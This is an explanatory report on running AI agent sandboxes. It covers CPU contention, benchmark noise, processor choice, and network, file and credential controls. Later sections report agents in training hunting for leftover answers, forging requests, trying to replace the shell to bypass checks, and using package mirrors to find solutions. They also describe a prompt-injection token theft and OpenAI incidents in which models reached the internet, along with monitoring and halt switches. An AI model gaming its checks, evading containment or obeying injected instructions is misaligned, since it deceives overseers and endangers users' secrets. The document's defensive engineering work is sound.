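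Overcommit raised the average score even though it slows programs down, probably because AlgoTune scores a program by its speed relative to a reference program. If other sandboxes happen to slow the reference more, the agent's program scores higher than it should.

The spread matters more than the average. With 32 tasks and a standard deviation of 278%, the average is uncertain by about 49 points either way, and an individual score under overcommit is a very poor measure of the program. TideSand's spread is about a twentieth as large, but still nearly three times that of a repeated strict run, so Li and colleagues are generous in calling TideSand and strict runs almost indistinguishable.

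The replay also leaves out how the distorted timings could change an agent's decisions. A live agent would have read them while it worked and might have kept a slower version of its program that looked fast only because the server was quiet when it ran.

TideSand doesn't remove all contention. On AlgoTune with Sonnet, its fidelity stayed between 93% and 96% as the researchers varied its settings, so at least one call in 25 still ran too slowly. They attribute part of this to contention for memory bandwidth, which they found no ready-made way to isolate between sandboxes. Memory bandwidth is also one of the shared resources behind the last 17% of delay in DeepSeek's chess test.

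### Benchmark scores depend on the server

Few benchmarks score speed directly, but the resources a sandbox gets can still affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official leaderboard. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container the resources the benchmark specifies and killed any container that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed their limits temporarily.

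Anthropic's engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

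Most of that gain came above three times the specified resources. Up to that level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, and the score didn't change significantly. Above it, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use approaches that needed the extra resources. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python data science packages, which runs out of memory under tight limits. Other models write the mathematics themselves and succeed under tight or generous limits.

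The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards with scepticism unless the test conditions match.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different harness and more models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2 with the benchmark's limits and again without its memory and agent time limits, averaging five runs for each score.

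| Model | With limits | Without limits | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | +9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | +3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | +1.8 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points, but the actual range was wider, and weaker models gained little. Some models also changed rank. GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 6 points with limits and trailed it by 1 without them, though each score is uncertain by about 4 points. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time. These gains can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Gupta and colleagues relaxed time and memory limits together.

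Time limits alone can also change a comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1, in which more than half of failed attempts still ended because time ran out. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a basic harness made for the benchmark. Raising the limits by up to 32 times closed most of that gap, so the harnesses differed mainly in speed.

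These studies changed the configured limits, not the number of neighbours, so they don't measure contention. But a crowded server gives a sandbox less than its configured share, which has a similar effect to a tighter limit. When Gupta and colleagues packed several tasks onto one machine, the tasks shared its network connection, so downloads took longer and the agents had less time left to work.

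The size of the effect depends on the share of a task's time spent on tool calls. If every tool call took 45.2% longer, as in the unprotected chess test, the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured would take about 9% longer with one model and 16% longer with the other. A task that normally finishes well within its time limit would still finish in time, but one that normally finishes with a tenth of its time left could fail.

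Benchmark designers can set limits that allow for this. Where a limit had proved too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it, usually to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests need. A 45% slowdown would use up nearly all of that margin. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

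Setting a sandbox's maximum memory above its guaranteed memory is a form of overcommit. A server with 512 GB of memory can guarantee 4 GB to each of 128 sandboxes. If each may use up to 12 GB, their maximums total 1,536 GB, three times what the server has. This works only if few sandboxes approach their maximums at the same time.

Developers use very different settings. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports giving every Terminal-Bench 2.0 sandbox 32 CPUs and 48 GB, compared with 2 CPUs and 8 GB for the other coding benchmarks. A Terminal-Bench score from the larger sandboxes is hard to compare with one from a server that enforces each task's resource specification.

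Infrastructure is not the only source of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Repeating the benchmark averages out that variation, but not the effect of a server that is always too small or always too busy at the same stage of a job.

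### Wrong rewards in training

The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. If contention occasionally makes a correct fix fail its tests, the model gets a few wrong rewards among many right ones, and training slows down a little. But the model can learn from contention that always affects the same kind of work. Heavy test suites and large compilations need the most processor time, so a full server affects them most. A model trained under these conditions might learn to avoid running the full tests, although no published experiment has checked this.

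Tasks that reward speed are the most exposed to distortion from shared processor time. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives an agent 4 or 8 cores and up to eight hours to speed up an application, and times only the application when computing the reward. The benchmark excludes runs that an outside service interrupted, but scores runs in which the agent caused the system to run out of memory. This distinction can be hard to make on an overcommitted server, where a process killed because of its neighbours' memory use exits with the same code, 137, as one that exceeded its own limit. The operator would need the kernel's log to tell them apart.

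Scoring is easier to protect than the whole rollout. Amazon's training system already grades work in separate sandboxes, and an operator could run those sandboxes on reserved cores while the agents' own commands share the remaining cores. That would keep the reward accurate, but an agent that times its own experiments would still get misleading results during the rollout.

### Most tool calls are short

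Many operators could reasonably object that these slowdowns matter little because most tool calls finish quickly, and the measurements partly support this. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, reading or editing a file took less than half a second, and shell commands averaged 4–6 seconds. A 5-second command that takes 45% longer delays the agent by just over 2 seconds, which a user waiting for the model would hardly notice. Li and colleagues also found the smallest difference between TideSand and plain overcommit on Terminal-Bench, because its calls are short and rarely fill the server.

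But shell time is spread unevenly across calls. Running tests took 73% of it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM, and tests are the commands most likely to have time limits and to decide whether the agent succeeded. In Gupta and colleagues' results, a few heavy tasks likewise produced most of the gain.

For ordinary coding sessions, dense overcommit with DeepSeek's two classes therefore seems sensible, because it uses existing Linux features and only a few sandboxes need the protected class. TideSand's extra machinery is worth running where agents measure performance or where a job mixes many heavy calls. Its 30% CPU margin would be wasteful on a server whose sandboxes mostly edit files.

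## Choosing processors for sandboxes

The choice of processor also affects how much the sandboxes sharing it slow one another. A chip designer can use a given amount of power for a few fast cores or many slower ones, and the server processors promoted for agents in 2026 have between 88 and 288 cores. The buyer then decides how much memory to install for each core and whether to turn on SMT. Vendors summarize all this in one figure, such as agents per watt, which means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor assumed a sandbox does.

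### Which work needs a fast core

Most of a coding session runs in sequence, because the model needs each result to choose the next command. Many of these commands use only one thread, so extra cores don't speed them up. Other work can run in parallel. A compiler can build many files at once, a test runner can split a suite among several processes, and a main agent can launch sub-agents with their own tools.

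Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how hardware settings affect the time agents' tasks take in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They recorded a Qwen model working on 39 Terminal-Bench tasks, replayed the same responses on a desktop Intel processor with eight fast cores, and subtracted the model's time. Giving one agent four cores instead of one shortened the median task time by 3–4%, and eight cores gave no further improvement. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz shortened it by 15%, from 12.05 to 10.28 seconds. Doubling the memory speed changed it by about 1% or less.

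Clock speed mattered most, but its effect was small relative to the increase in speed. If part of a task's time is fixed and the rest shrinks in proportion to clock speed, the two medians imply that only about 27% of the time at 2.5 GHz depended on the clock. The tasks probably spent much of the remaining time waiting for the disk, the network or delays built into programs, which a faster core can't shorten.

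When eight agents ran at once, each on its own core, the median task took 20% longer than with one agent running alone, because the agents shared the last-level cache and the path to memory. The same increase in clock speed now cut the median task time by 25%. Speeding up the shared cache and the links between cores from 1 to 3 GHz cut it by 9–16%, compared with 2–5% for a single agent. A busy sandbox server is closer to this case, though it can run hundreds of agents, and this test ran only eight on a desktop chip.

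Adiletta and colleagues also cite two server experiments. In one, eight Codex sandboxes sharing 128 cores took 1.22 times as long as eight with 16 cores each. In the other, Choi and colleagues cut the response time of a question-answering workload 13-fold by going from 2 to 8 cores. Four times as many cores can't do the work 13 times faster, so most of that gain must have come from clearing a queue of requests. Sandboxes therefore benefit from having enough cores to keep commands from waiting, as well as fast cores that shorten each command.

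NVIDIA, which sells server processors as well as GPUs, argues that operators should buy one balanced processor design for all agent sessions. In records of 163,594 sessions, more than 97% had a unique profile, so NVIDIA argues that operators can't match different processors to different sessions. The sessions followed a long sequential chain with occasional bursts of parallel work. In one 33-minute Claude Code session, the main agent worked through ordered steps for most of the run while sub-agents started and finished. Thread speed matters during the bursts too, because the main agent often waits for its sub-agents to finish.

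The sequential pattern is plausible, but the sequence includes the time the model spends writing. Under Amdahl's law, which NVIDIA itself cites, speeding up one part of a job can save at most that part's share of the total time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, tool calls took 20% and 35% of task time, so cores 1.5 times as fast would save at most 7% and 12%.

The 97% figure also depends on how finely NVIDIA distinguishes profiles, and sessions with different profiles may run equally well on the same chip. NVIDIA sells a single 88-core model, so its conclusion suits its product line. AMD sells a wide range, and its *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) argues the opposite, that running sandboxes, feeding data to GPUs and running ordinary business software each need a different processor.

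Fast cores matter more when a task has a deadline. NVIDIA points out that in reinforcement learning, some test results arrive too late to influence the next update, which wastes the GPU time used to produce the attempt. Faster cores also let more tests finish within their time limits.

### Memory and threads per core

The right amount of memory per core depends on how much each sandbox uses. DeepSeek's fleet has about 8.3 GB per core. NVIDIA's 88-core Vera processor can have up to 1.5 TB of memory, or 17 GB per core, but the configuration NVIDIA recommends for a full rack has 8.9 GB per core.

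AMD's speed tests of its 256-core processor used 1 TB of memory, or 4 GB per core. With sandboxes like DeepSeek's at peak, which have 0.66 GB of memory and 0.079 of a core each, that machine would run out of memory at about 1,550 sandboxes, although its cores could support about 3,200. AMD chose this configuration for a benchmark, and buyers can install more memory. A high-density system needs about 2 TB per processor, or many of the cores will sit idle.

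NVIDIA warns that turning off some of a processor's cores to boost the rest can leave 8 GB of memory unused for each idle core.

Adiletta and colleagues also tested SMT by giving each agent the second thread of its own core. Compared with runs without the second thread, the median task took 10% longer with four agents and 4% less time with eight. The experiment didn't test putting two sandboxes on one core, which is the choice operators face.

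Vera divides each core's resources between its two threads instead of letting them take turns. NVIDIA says this gives each thread steadier speed, and users can choose between more threads and faster ones while the machine is running. Steadier speed would help tool-call fidelity, though a thread with a fixed share of the core presumably can't use resources the other thread leaves idle. On other chips, an operator can keep SMT on for ordinary sandboxes and use core scheduling, as DeepSeek does, for the few that need protection.

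### The main products

| Processor | Cores | Threads | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | 176 | 250–450 W, adjustable |
| AMD EPYC 9686F | 96 | 192 | 500 W |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 256 | 500 W |
| Arm AGI | 136 | 136 | 300 W |
| AMD EPYC 9996 | 256 | 512 | 600 W |

NVIDIA designed Vera's cores and put them on a single piece of silicon, so every core is about equally far from memory and the shared cache. NVIDIA sells the processors in ordinary servers and in liquid-cooled racks that hold 256 of them. It delivered the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI.

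Vera's cores run the Arm instruction set, so programs compiled for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors, need recompiling or slow emulation. For an operator with a hundred thousand x86 task images, rebuilding and retesting them could be a bigger obstacle than the price of the hardware.

AMD's sixth-generation EPYC, code-named Venice, runs x86 software unchanged. AMD announced general availability in November 2026, although part of the range won't ship until 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. The 256-core EPYC 9996 is AMD's main offering for sandboxes, while AMD intends faster models with fewer cores for servers that feed GPUs. AMD also sells Helion racks with up to 36,864 cores (73,728 threads).

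Arm, which licenses its designs to most makers of Arm chips, now has its own server processor, the AGI CPU, with one thread per core. AMD (2026) estimates that it scores 7.15 per core on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of test programs, compared with 8.29 for Nvidia's Vera, using the same compiler for both. Arm's chip is slower per core, but by these figures it does about twice as much work per rated watt. AMD competes with both Arm and Nvidia.

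Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 fast cores. Its newer Clearwater Forest line has up to 288 smaller cores and is Intel's attempt to regain the lead in performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*.

### What "22,500 environments" means

NVIDIA advertises its Vera rack as supporting more than 22,500 concurrent CPU environments. That figure comes from counting one environment for each of the rack's 22,528 cores (256 processors with 88 cores each), not from a test. NVIDIA justifies this by saying that operators often give each environment a dedicated core. That may be true where agents measure how fast programs run, but DeepSeek's production servers hold about 12.7 sandboxes per core at peak.

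Applying other assumptions to the same rack, with 200 TB of memory, gives very different capacities.

| Assumption about each sandbox | Sandboxes per rack |
|---|---|
| 8 reserved cores, as in AlgoTune | 2,816 |
| One dedicated core (NVIDIA) | 22,528 |
| Half a core, the limit Raj and colleagues recommend for CPU-heavy work | 45,056 |
| 4 GB of memory, the peak of a heavy test run | 50,000 |
| 0.132 of a core, the average with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Zheng and colleagues' tests | 171,000 |
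| DeepSeek's peak density | 285,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 because they assume different workloads. They don't account for differences in processor speed, and the last two leave no margin for bursts. At DeepSeek's density, the sandboxes would need about 188 TB of memory, which just fits.

AMD counts one agent per hardware thread. Under AMD's rule, the Vera rack would hold 45,056 agents, and under NVIDIA's rule, AMD's largest Helion rack would hold 36,864 instead of 73,728. Neither rule describes a real sandbox, but either gives a fair comparison if the buyer applies it to both racks.

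Some comparisons also become outdated quickly. NVIDIA claims its rack has more than four times the capacity of x86 racks, which implies an x86 rack with fewer than 5,700 cores. The Venice racks in AMD's July 2026 presentation have between 24,576 and 49,152 cores.

### The rival speed claims

NVIDIA claims up to 1.5 times the performance per core of AMD's Venice, while AMD claims 1.2 times the performance per core of Vera. Both companies base their claims on SPEC CPU 2026, a newer version of the same benchmark, whose "rate" score measures how much work a fully loaded machine completes. They disagree mainly because they chose different AMD processors for the comparison, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* explains. These are the scores for servers with two processors each.

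| | Vera | 96-core EPYC | 256-core EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 925 | 1,210 | 2,070 |
| Score per core | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Score per rated watt | 1.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.7 |

NVIDIA compared Vera with the 256-core chip, which has more but slower cores, and AMD compared Vera with its own 96-core chip. The 96-core result is a range of scores per watt because AMD listed 600 watts for its test, while the closest product on sale, the 9686F, is rated at 500 watts.

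NVIDIA's figure of 1.5 needs a further discount because NVIDIA measured Vera but only estimated the AMD chip's results. It based its estimates for individual programs, including compilers and Python, on AMD's overall score of 2,070 and its own measurements of AMD's previous generation. The 1.5 is the highest of four ratios calculated this way, while the overall scores give a ratio of 1.3.

In July, AMD reported that its 96-core EPYC was 1.7 times as fast per core as Vera on SPEC CPU 2017, but it used its own optimising compiler on the EPYC and a general-purpose one on Vera. With the same compiler on both chips and the newer benchmark, the EPYC was 1.2 times as fast. The smaller figure is more useful because agents mostly run software that others have compiled with ordinary settings.

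AMD's best-known claim is that EPYC can host about 3.3 times as many agents per watt as Vera. AMD calculated this by dividing hardware threads by rated power, without running any agents. The 256-core EPYC has 512 threads at 400 watts, or 1.28 per watt, and Vera has 176 threads at 450 watts, or 0.39 per watt. But AMD rated the same EPYC at 600 watts in its speed tests, and at that power the ratio falls to 2.2. If the EPYC stays at 400 watts and Vera runs at 250, the lowest setting that NVIDIA lists, the ratio is 1.8.

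The benchmark scores give a better estimate than the thread counts because they measure work done. On those benchmarks, the 256-core EPYC does about 1.7 times as much work per rated watt as Vera. That is a substantial advantage, but about half what AMD advertises.

AMD makes a separate claim of 3.3 times the performance per rack. Its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) models a 100-kilowatt rack on six workloads, most of them web servers, databases and similar services. AMD had no Vera to test, so it multiplied its results for Grace, NVIDIA's previous processor, by 1.63, a ratio from outside benchmarks. On the SPEC workload, the one closest to compilers and scripts, the estimated lead was 2.4 times.

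### Independent tests

Phoronix, which tests Linux hardware, published the first outside results for Vera in May 2026. Its reviewer ran the tests at NVIDIA's headquarters, and NVIDIA limited them to the workloads it was targeting. According to NVIDIA, Vera averaged 10% faster than AMD's previous-generation high-frequency chip and built a Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest result Phoronix measured in that test. The reviewer couldn't measure power, so the results don't settle the dispute over efficiency.

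Phoronix published wider tests of AMD's chips in November. Centrum.cz's *Testy*, a Czech summary of the results, reports that the EPYC 9996 averaged at least twice the performance of the Xeon 6980P. In nine workloads where Phoronix measured power, the EPYC did 1.95 to 4.31 times as much work per watt as the Xeon, averaging 2.75. The 96-core EPYC 9686F was 16% faster than AMD's previous 192-core chip, or about 2.3 times as fast per core.

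In Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking*, also from November, the 9686F clearly outperformed Vera, which supports AMD's claim about its faster cores. None of these tests used a server full of agent sandboxes, where memory, start-up bursts and page cache can matter as much as the processor.

An operator whose sandboxes mostly edit files and run short commands should favour cores per watt and plenty of memory, and so choose a dense chip such as the 256-core EPYC. Vera or a 96-core EPYC makes sense when agents time their own programs or training jobs wait for the slowest test. An operator can check the choice cheaply by replaying a day's recorded tool calls on a rented machine of each kind.

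### Shortage and the ratio of CPUs to GPUs

In 2026, many buyers had little choice of server processors. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the rising demand in June. A month later, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026), published in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that shortages had spread from GPUs to memory, networking equipment and then server processors. Intel and AMD were reportedly tying Chinese cloud and internet companies to long-term supply commitments.

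AMD expects the market for data-centre CPUs to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, and sales of AI accelerators, mainly GPUs, to grow from about $200 billion to $1.4 trillion. For every dollar that data centres spend on accelerators, spending on CPUs would rise only from 13 cents to 16. AMD sells both, so it has an interest in large forecasts.

The number of CPU cores a company needs per GPU depends heavily on how tightly it packs its sandboxes. AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs, has about 4,600 CPU cores, or 64 per GPU, and those cores mainly feed the GPUs. If each GPU serves 100 agents at a time, an operator that dedicates one core to each sandbox needs another 100 cores per GPU. At DeepSeek's density, 8 extra cores would be enough, although faster models would require more.

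## Limiting files, network access and credentials

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox if the sandbox holds a secret and has a network connection. The agent can read the secret and send it out using only the access it was given, so the type of sandbox boundary makes no difference.

Suppose the agent fixing the date bug has a GitHub access token in its sandbox so that it can push the fix. It looks up a date library online, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the sandbox's settings, including the token, to an outside server. Models usually ignore such text, but this one follows it. Whoever planted the instruction can now change the project's code from any computer, even after the operator deletes the sandbox.

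An outbound filter that allows only GitHub and the library's website stops the agent from sending the token to an outside server. But the attacker could still tell the agent to post the token in a public GitHub comment. Keeping the token out of the sandbox stops both attacks. The attacker can then only make the agent misuse its own access, for instance by pushing a harmful change. The operator can limit that damage by letting the agent push only to a branch that a person reviews.

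### File and socket rules

Linux gives every file an owner and a set of permissions, but the administrator account, root, can override most of them. Agents often run as root inside a sandbox because installing software tends to require it. DSec therefore also uses AppArmor, a Linux security feature that lets an operator write a profile listing the files a group of processes may read or write and the sockets (endpoints for exchanging messages between programs) they may use. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the ordinary permissions and then the profile, and it refuses the request if either check fails, so the profile can block even root.

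These rules address behaviour that Huang and colleagues describe in agents during training. The agents searched the sandbox for leftover answers, including in the logs of chronus, the program that runs their shell commands. They also tried to send chronus forged user requests and to replace the shell program it relies on, which could have let them bypass later checks. If any of this had worked, a task would have looked solved and the model would have been rewarded for cheating.

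The profiles block access to chronus's logs and sockets. One agent then tried to reach a protected file through an obscure file-system operation. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down, which probably disrupted every sandbox that kept files there. A profile blocks only the ways of reaching a file that its author listed, and agents under training pressure find others.

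On a developer's laptop, the developer's own files most need protection. The sandbox that Anthropic built into Claude Code restricts both the file paths a command can use and the domains it can contact. According to the software news site InfoQ (2025), Anthropic considers both necessary because without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the keys the developer uses to log in to other machines, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

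This sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs. According to Anthropic, it does not cover Claude Code's built-in tools, its hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) or its MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools through a common protocol). Covering those requires running the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox.

A second gap is in the default settings. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. That may suit a developer who is watching the screen, but in an automated system nobody reads the warning, so the operator should turn on the setting that makes a failed start an error.

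### Blocking the network by default

A default-deny policy blocks all egress except to the destinations a task needs. The operator has to know which servers are useful, which is much easier than knowing which are hostile.

Huang and colleagues give an example request for a DSec sandbox that allows access to PyPI, the main source of Python packages, and blocks NPM, its JavaScript counterpart. Each sandbox has its own eBPF program, which checks the address, port (a number that identifies a service) and protocol of the sandbox's traffic and rejects anything outside the allowlist. The server installs this program from outside the sandbox, so the agent should not be able to edit it.

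Network traffic carries numeric addresses, not names such as pypi.org. Filtering by address is fast and covers every kind of traffic. However, large hosting companies serve thousands of websites from the same addresses, so a rule that allows one site can allow many others. Addresses also change. Both problems are smaller for DeepSeek's package mirrors (servers that keep copies of public packages) because the company runs them and chooses their addresses.

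To filter by domain name, an operator needs a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. Anthropic describes a strict arrangement for containers:

1. The operator starts the container with no network, so any direct connection fails.
2. The operator runs a proxy on the host and makes its socket available inside the container.
3. A small relay in the container passes programs' web requests to that socket.
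4. The proxy compares the requested domain with the allowlist and either connects or refuses. It can also log the request and add credentials to it.

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses, is a common weak point. A lookup passes through other servers to whoever runs the domain, so it can carry information out of a sandbox even when all other connections are closed. In Anthropic's arrangement, lookups also fail inside the container, and the proxy can do them for approved domains.

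Allowing access to a whole domain can still be too broad. Anthropic warns that the agent can send data to any domain on the list. GitHub, for example, hosts the attacker's repositories as well as the user's, so an agent allowed to reach it could send data to either. OpenShell, sandbox software from NVIDIA that Red Hat plans to build into its AI platform, can apply finer rules because it decrypts and inspects web requests. It also identifies the program behind each connection by a fingerprint of its file. A policy can then let the agent's own software reach GitHub's API while blocking every other process in the sandbox.

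Decryption exposes passwords and private data to the proxy, which makes the proxy a valuable target. It also prevents programs that accept only a website's own certificate from connecting through the proxy. Rules about programs do little to restrict interpreters, because a policy that allows Python also allows every Python script the agent writes.

### Mirrors that supply the answers

A package mirror can give agents access to more than the operator intended. Huang and colleagues found that agents looked for reachable mirrors and used them to search for existing solutions. Some retrieved public source code through a package service, and others installed newer releases of a package to look for the function they were supposed to write. The agents didn't steal or damage anything, but a score earned this way doesn't measure programming, and training on it teaches the model to search for answers.

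Huang and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's final output isn't a reliable way to tell whether it solved a task as intended. Network rules help by limiting each task to the package mirrors it needs. An operator could also run a mirror that offers only package versions older than the task, so that installing an update can't reveal the fix. The agent would then work with old software, which the task's tests usually expect.

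### Credentials the sandbox never holds

The most reliable way to protect a credential is to keep it somewhere the agent's code can't read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a hosted version of Claude Code that does this for Git credentials and for signing keys, which prove who made a change. When the agent pushes its date fix through a proxy of this kind, the request goes through roughly four steps:

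1. The Git program in the sandbox contacts the proxy instead of GitHub and identifies its session.
2. The proxy checks that this session may push to this repository.
3. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy, and the token stays outside.

Outbound filtering is still necessary with such a proxy, because the sandbox contains the project's source code, which may be private, and sometimes customer data. Red Hat argues that the proxy leaves even a compromised agent with nothing to steal, but this is true only of the keys.

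The proxy also adds the token to every request that fits its rules, regardless of what prompted the request. If instructions on the hostile web page lead the agent to push a harmful change to the repository it is working on, the proxy lets the push through. The operator therefore has to make the rules as narrow as the task. For example, a proxy can check that a push goes only to the branch set up for the session, and a database credential can permit reading but not deleting. Narrow rules also limit mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the production database deletion that Red Hat cites.

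For programs that can't work through a proxy and need a token in the sandbox, the operator can issue one that expires quickly and covers a single service. Red Hat follows a similar principle when it runs tools for agents that Anthropic hosts, giving each sandbox a key for its own environment and never the customer's main key.

A token that lasts an hour gives a thief far less time than one that lasts 90 days. But an automated attack can use a token within seconds of stealing it, so a short lifetime protects best against slower leaks, such as when someone later finds a token in a log or snapshot. Long sessions need replacement tokens, and the service that issues them has to be outside the sandbox, or the agent could request new ones indefinitely.

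### Limits on output, time and processes

Agents also cause damage by accident, and access rules do little to prevent it. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a standard command that prints the same line until it is stopped. Chronus was saving all output for the training program to collect later, and the saved text grew to tens of gigabytes.

An idle timeout may not catch a command that keeps printing, because its sandbox isn't idle. The platform needs to cap the output it saves from each command. Keeping the beginning and the end usually preserves what the model needs, since a test runner tends to print its summary last. A time limit on each command stops those that would never finish, and a cap on the number of processes stops a faulty script that keeps launching copies of itself. Cgroups can enforce the process cap along with the memory and processor limits. Each of these limits can also end legitimate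 work, so the harness should tell the model which limit a command reached. Otherwise the model may treat the failure as a bug in its code.

These limits would not have prevented the two kernel crashes that agents accidentally caused at DeepSeek. An operator can add a rule to block the file that `grep` read before the first crash, but that rule won't protect against other kernel bugs, so that protection has to come from the sandbox boundary.

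### Logs that the agent can't edit

Operators need a record of what happened when a control fails, and DSec's experience suggests keeping it outside the sandbox. Agents searched chronus's logs for answers because the logs were inside the sandbox, and an agent running as root might also alter a log it can reach.

Anthropic keeps the session log for its hosted agents outside their sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log is append-only, so programs can add entries but not change old ones. It holds every model call, tool call and result, which lets an engineer reconstruct a whole run. An egress proxy adds a record of which sites the sandbox contacted, and OpenShell links each connection to the program that made it.

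In the example of the hostile web page, the session log would show the agent reading the page, and the proxy's log would show the refused connection moments later. Together, the two logs would reveal the attack even though it failed. But a log doesn't stop an attack by itself, and a platform that runs millions of sandboxes a day produces far more entries than people can read.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

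METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's response is the most detailed public example of a company tightening the controls described in this section after they failed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It required stronger isolation for code that models write and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It also redesigned its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not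 by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls and the model's reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run.

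This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it covers. GPT-6 Sol's sandboxes cost a similar share, 20 cents for every dollar spent on the model, so monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running its tools. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on computing power and the second on list prices.

A second, smaller breach followed in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a model that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot and sent it at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, attributes the breach to a DNS configuration flaw. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

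After July, OpenAI cut most connections to the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it had its own agents attack these remaining services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. This is a strong argument for short allowlists. A logging service is still software that untrusted code can reach, though operators tend to treat it as harmless because it only receives data.

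When training resumed in October, OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the physical computer, and a network perimeter cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. A mistake in one sandbox's rules doesn't give the model internet access, because the perimeter still blocks the traffic.

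OpenAI continually tests this system by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests find only the flaws that current models can find, so the company has to repeat them as its models improve. OpenAI writes that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Stopping a run

The September breach exposed a weakness in how OpenAI stopped runs. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a halt switch named Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, a news report, explains how it works:

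1. Each research job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. When a monitoring system or a researcher orders a halt, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the model's servers refuse its later requests.

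Output stops within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each request. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests, the opposite of Claude Code's default when its sandbox can't start.

OpenAI put the switch in the model's servers because research jobs run many different programs that change often, and any of them might not respond to a stop command. The servers share a small amount of code, so one check covers every job. If the reviewer in September had been able to order such a halt when acknowledging the alert, the model's output would have ended in under four minutes.

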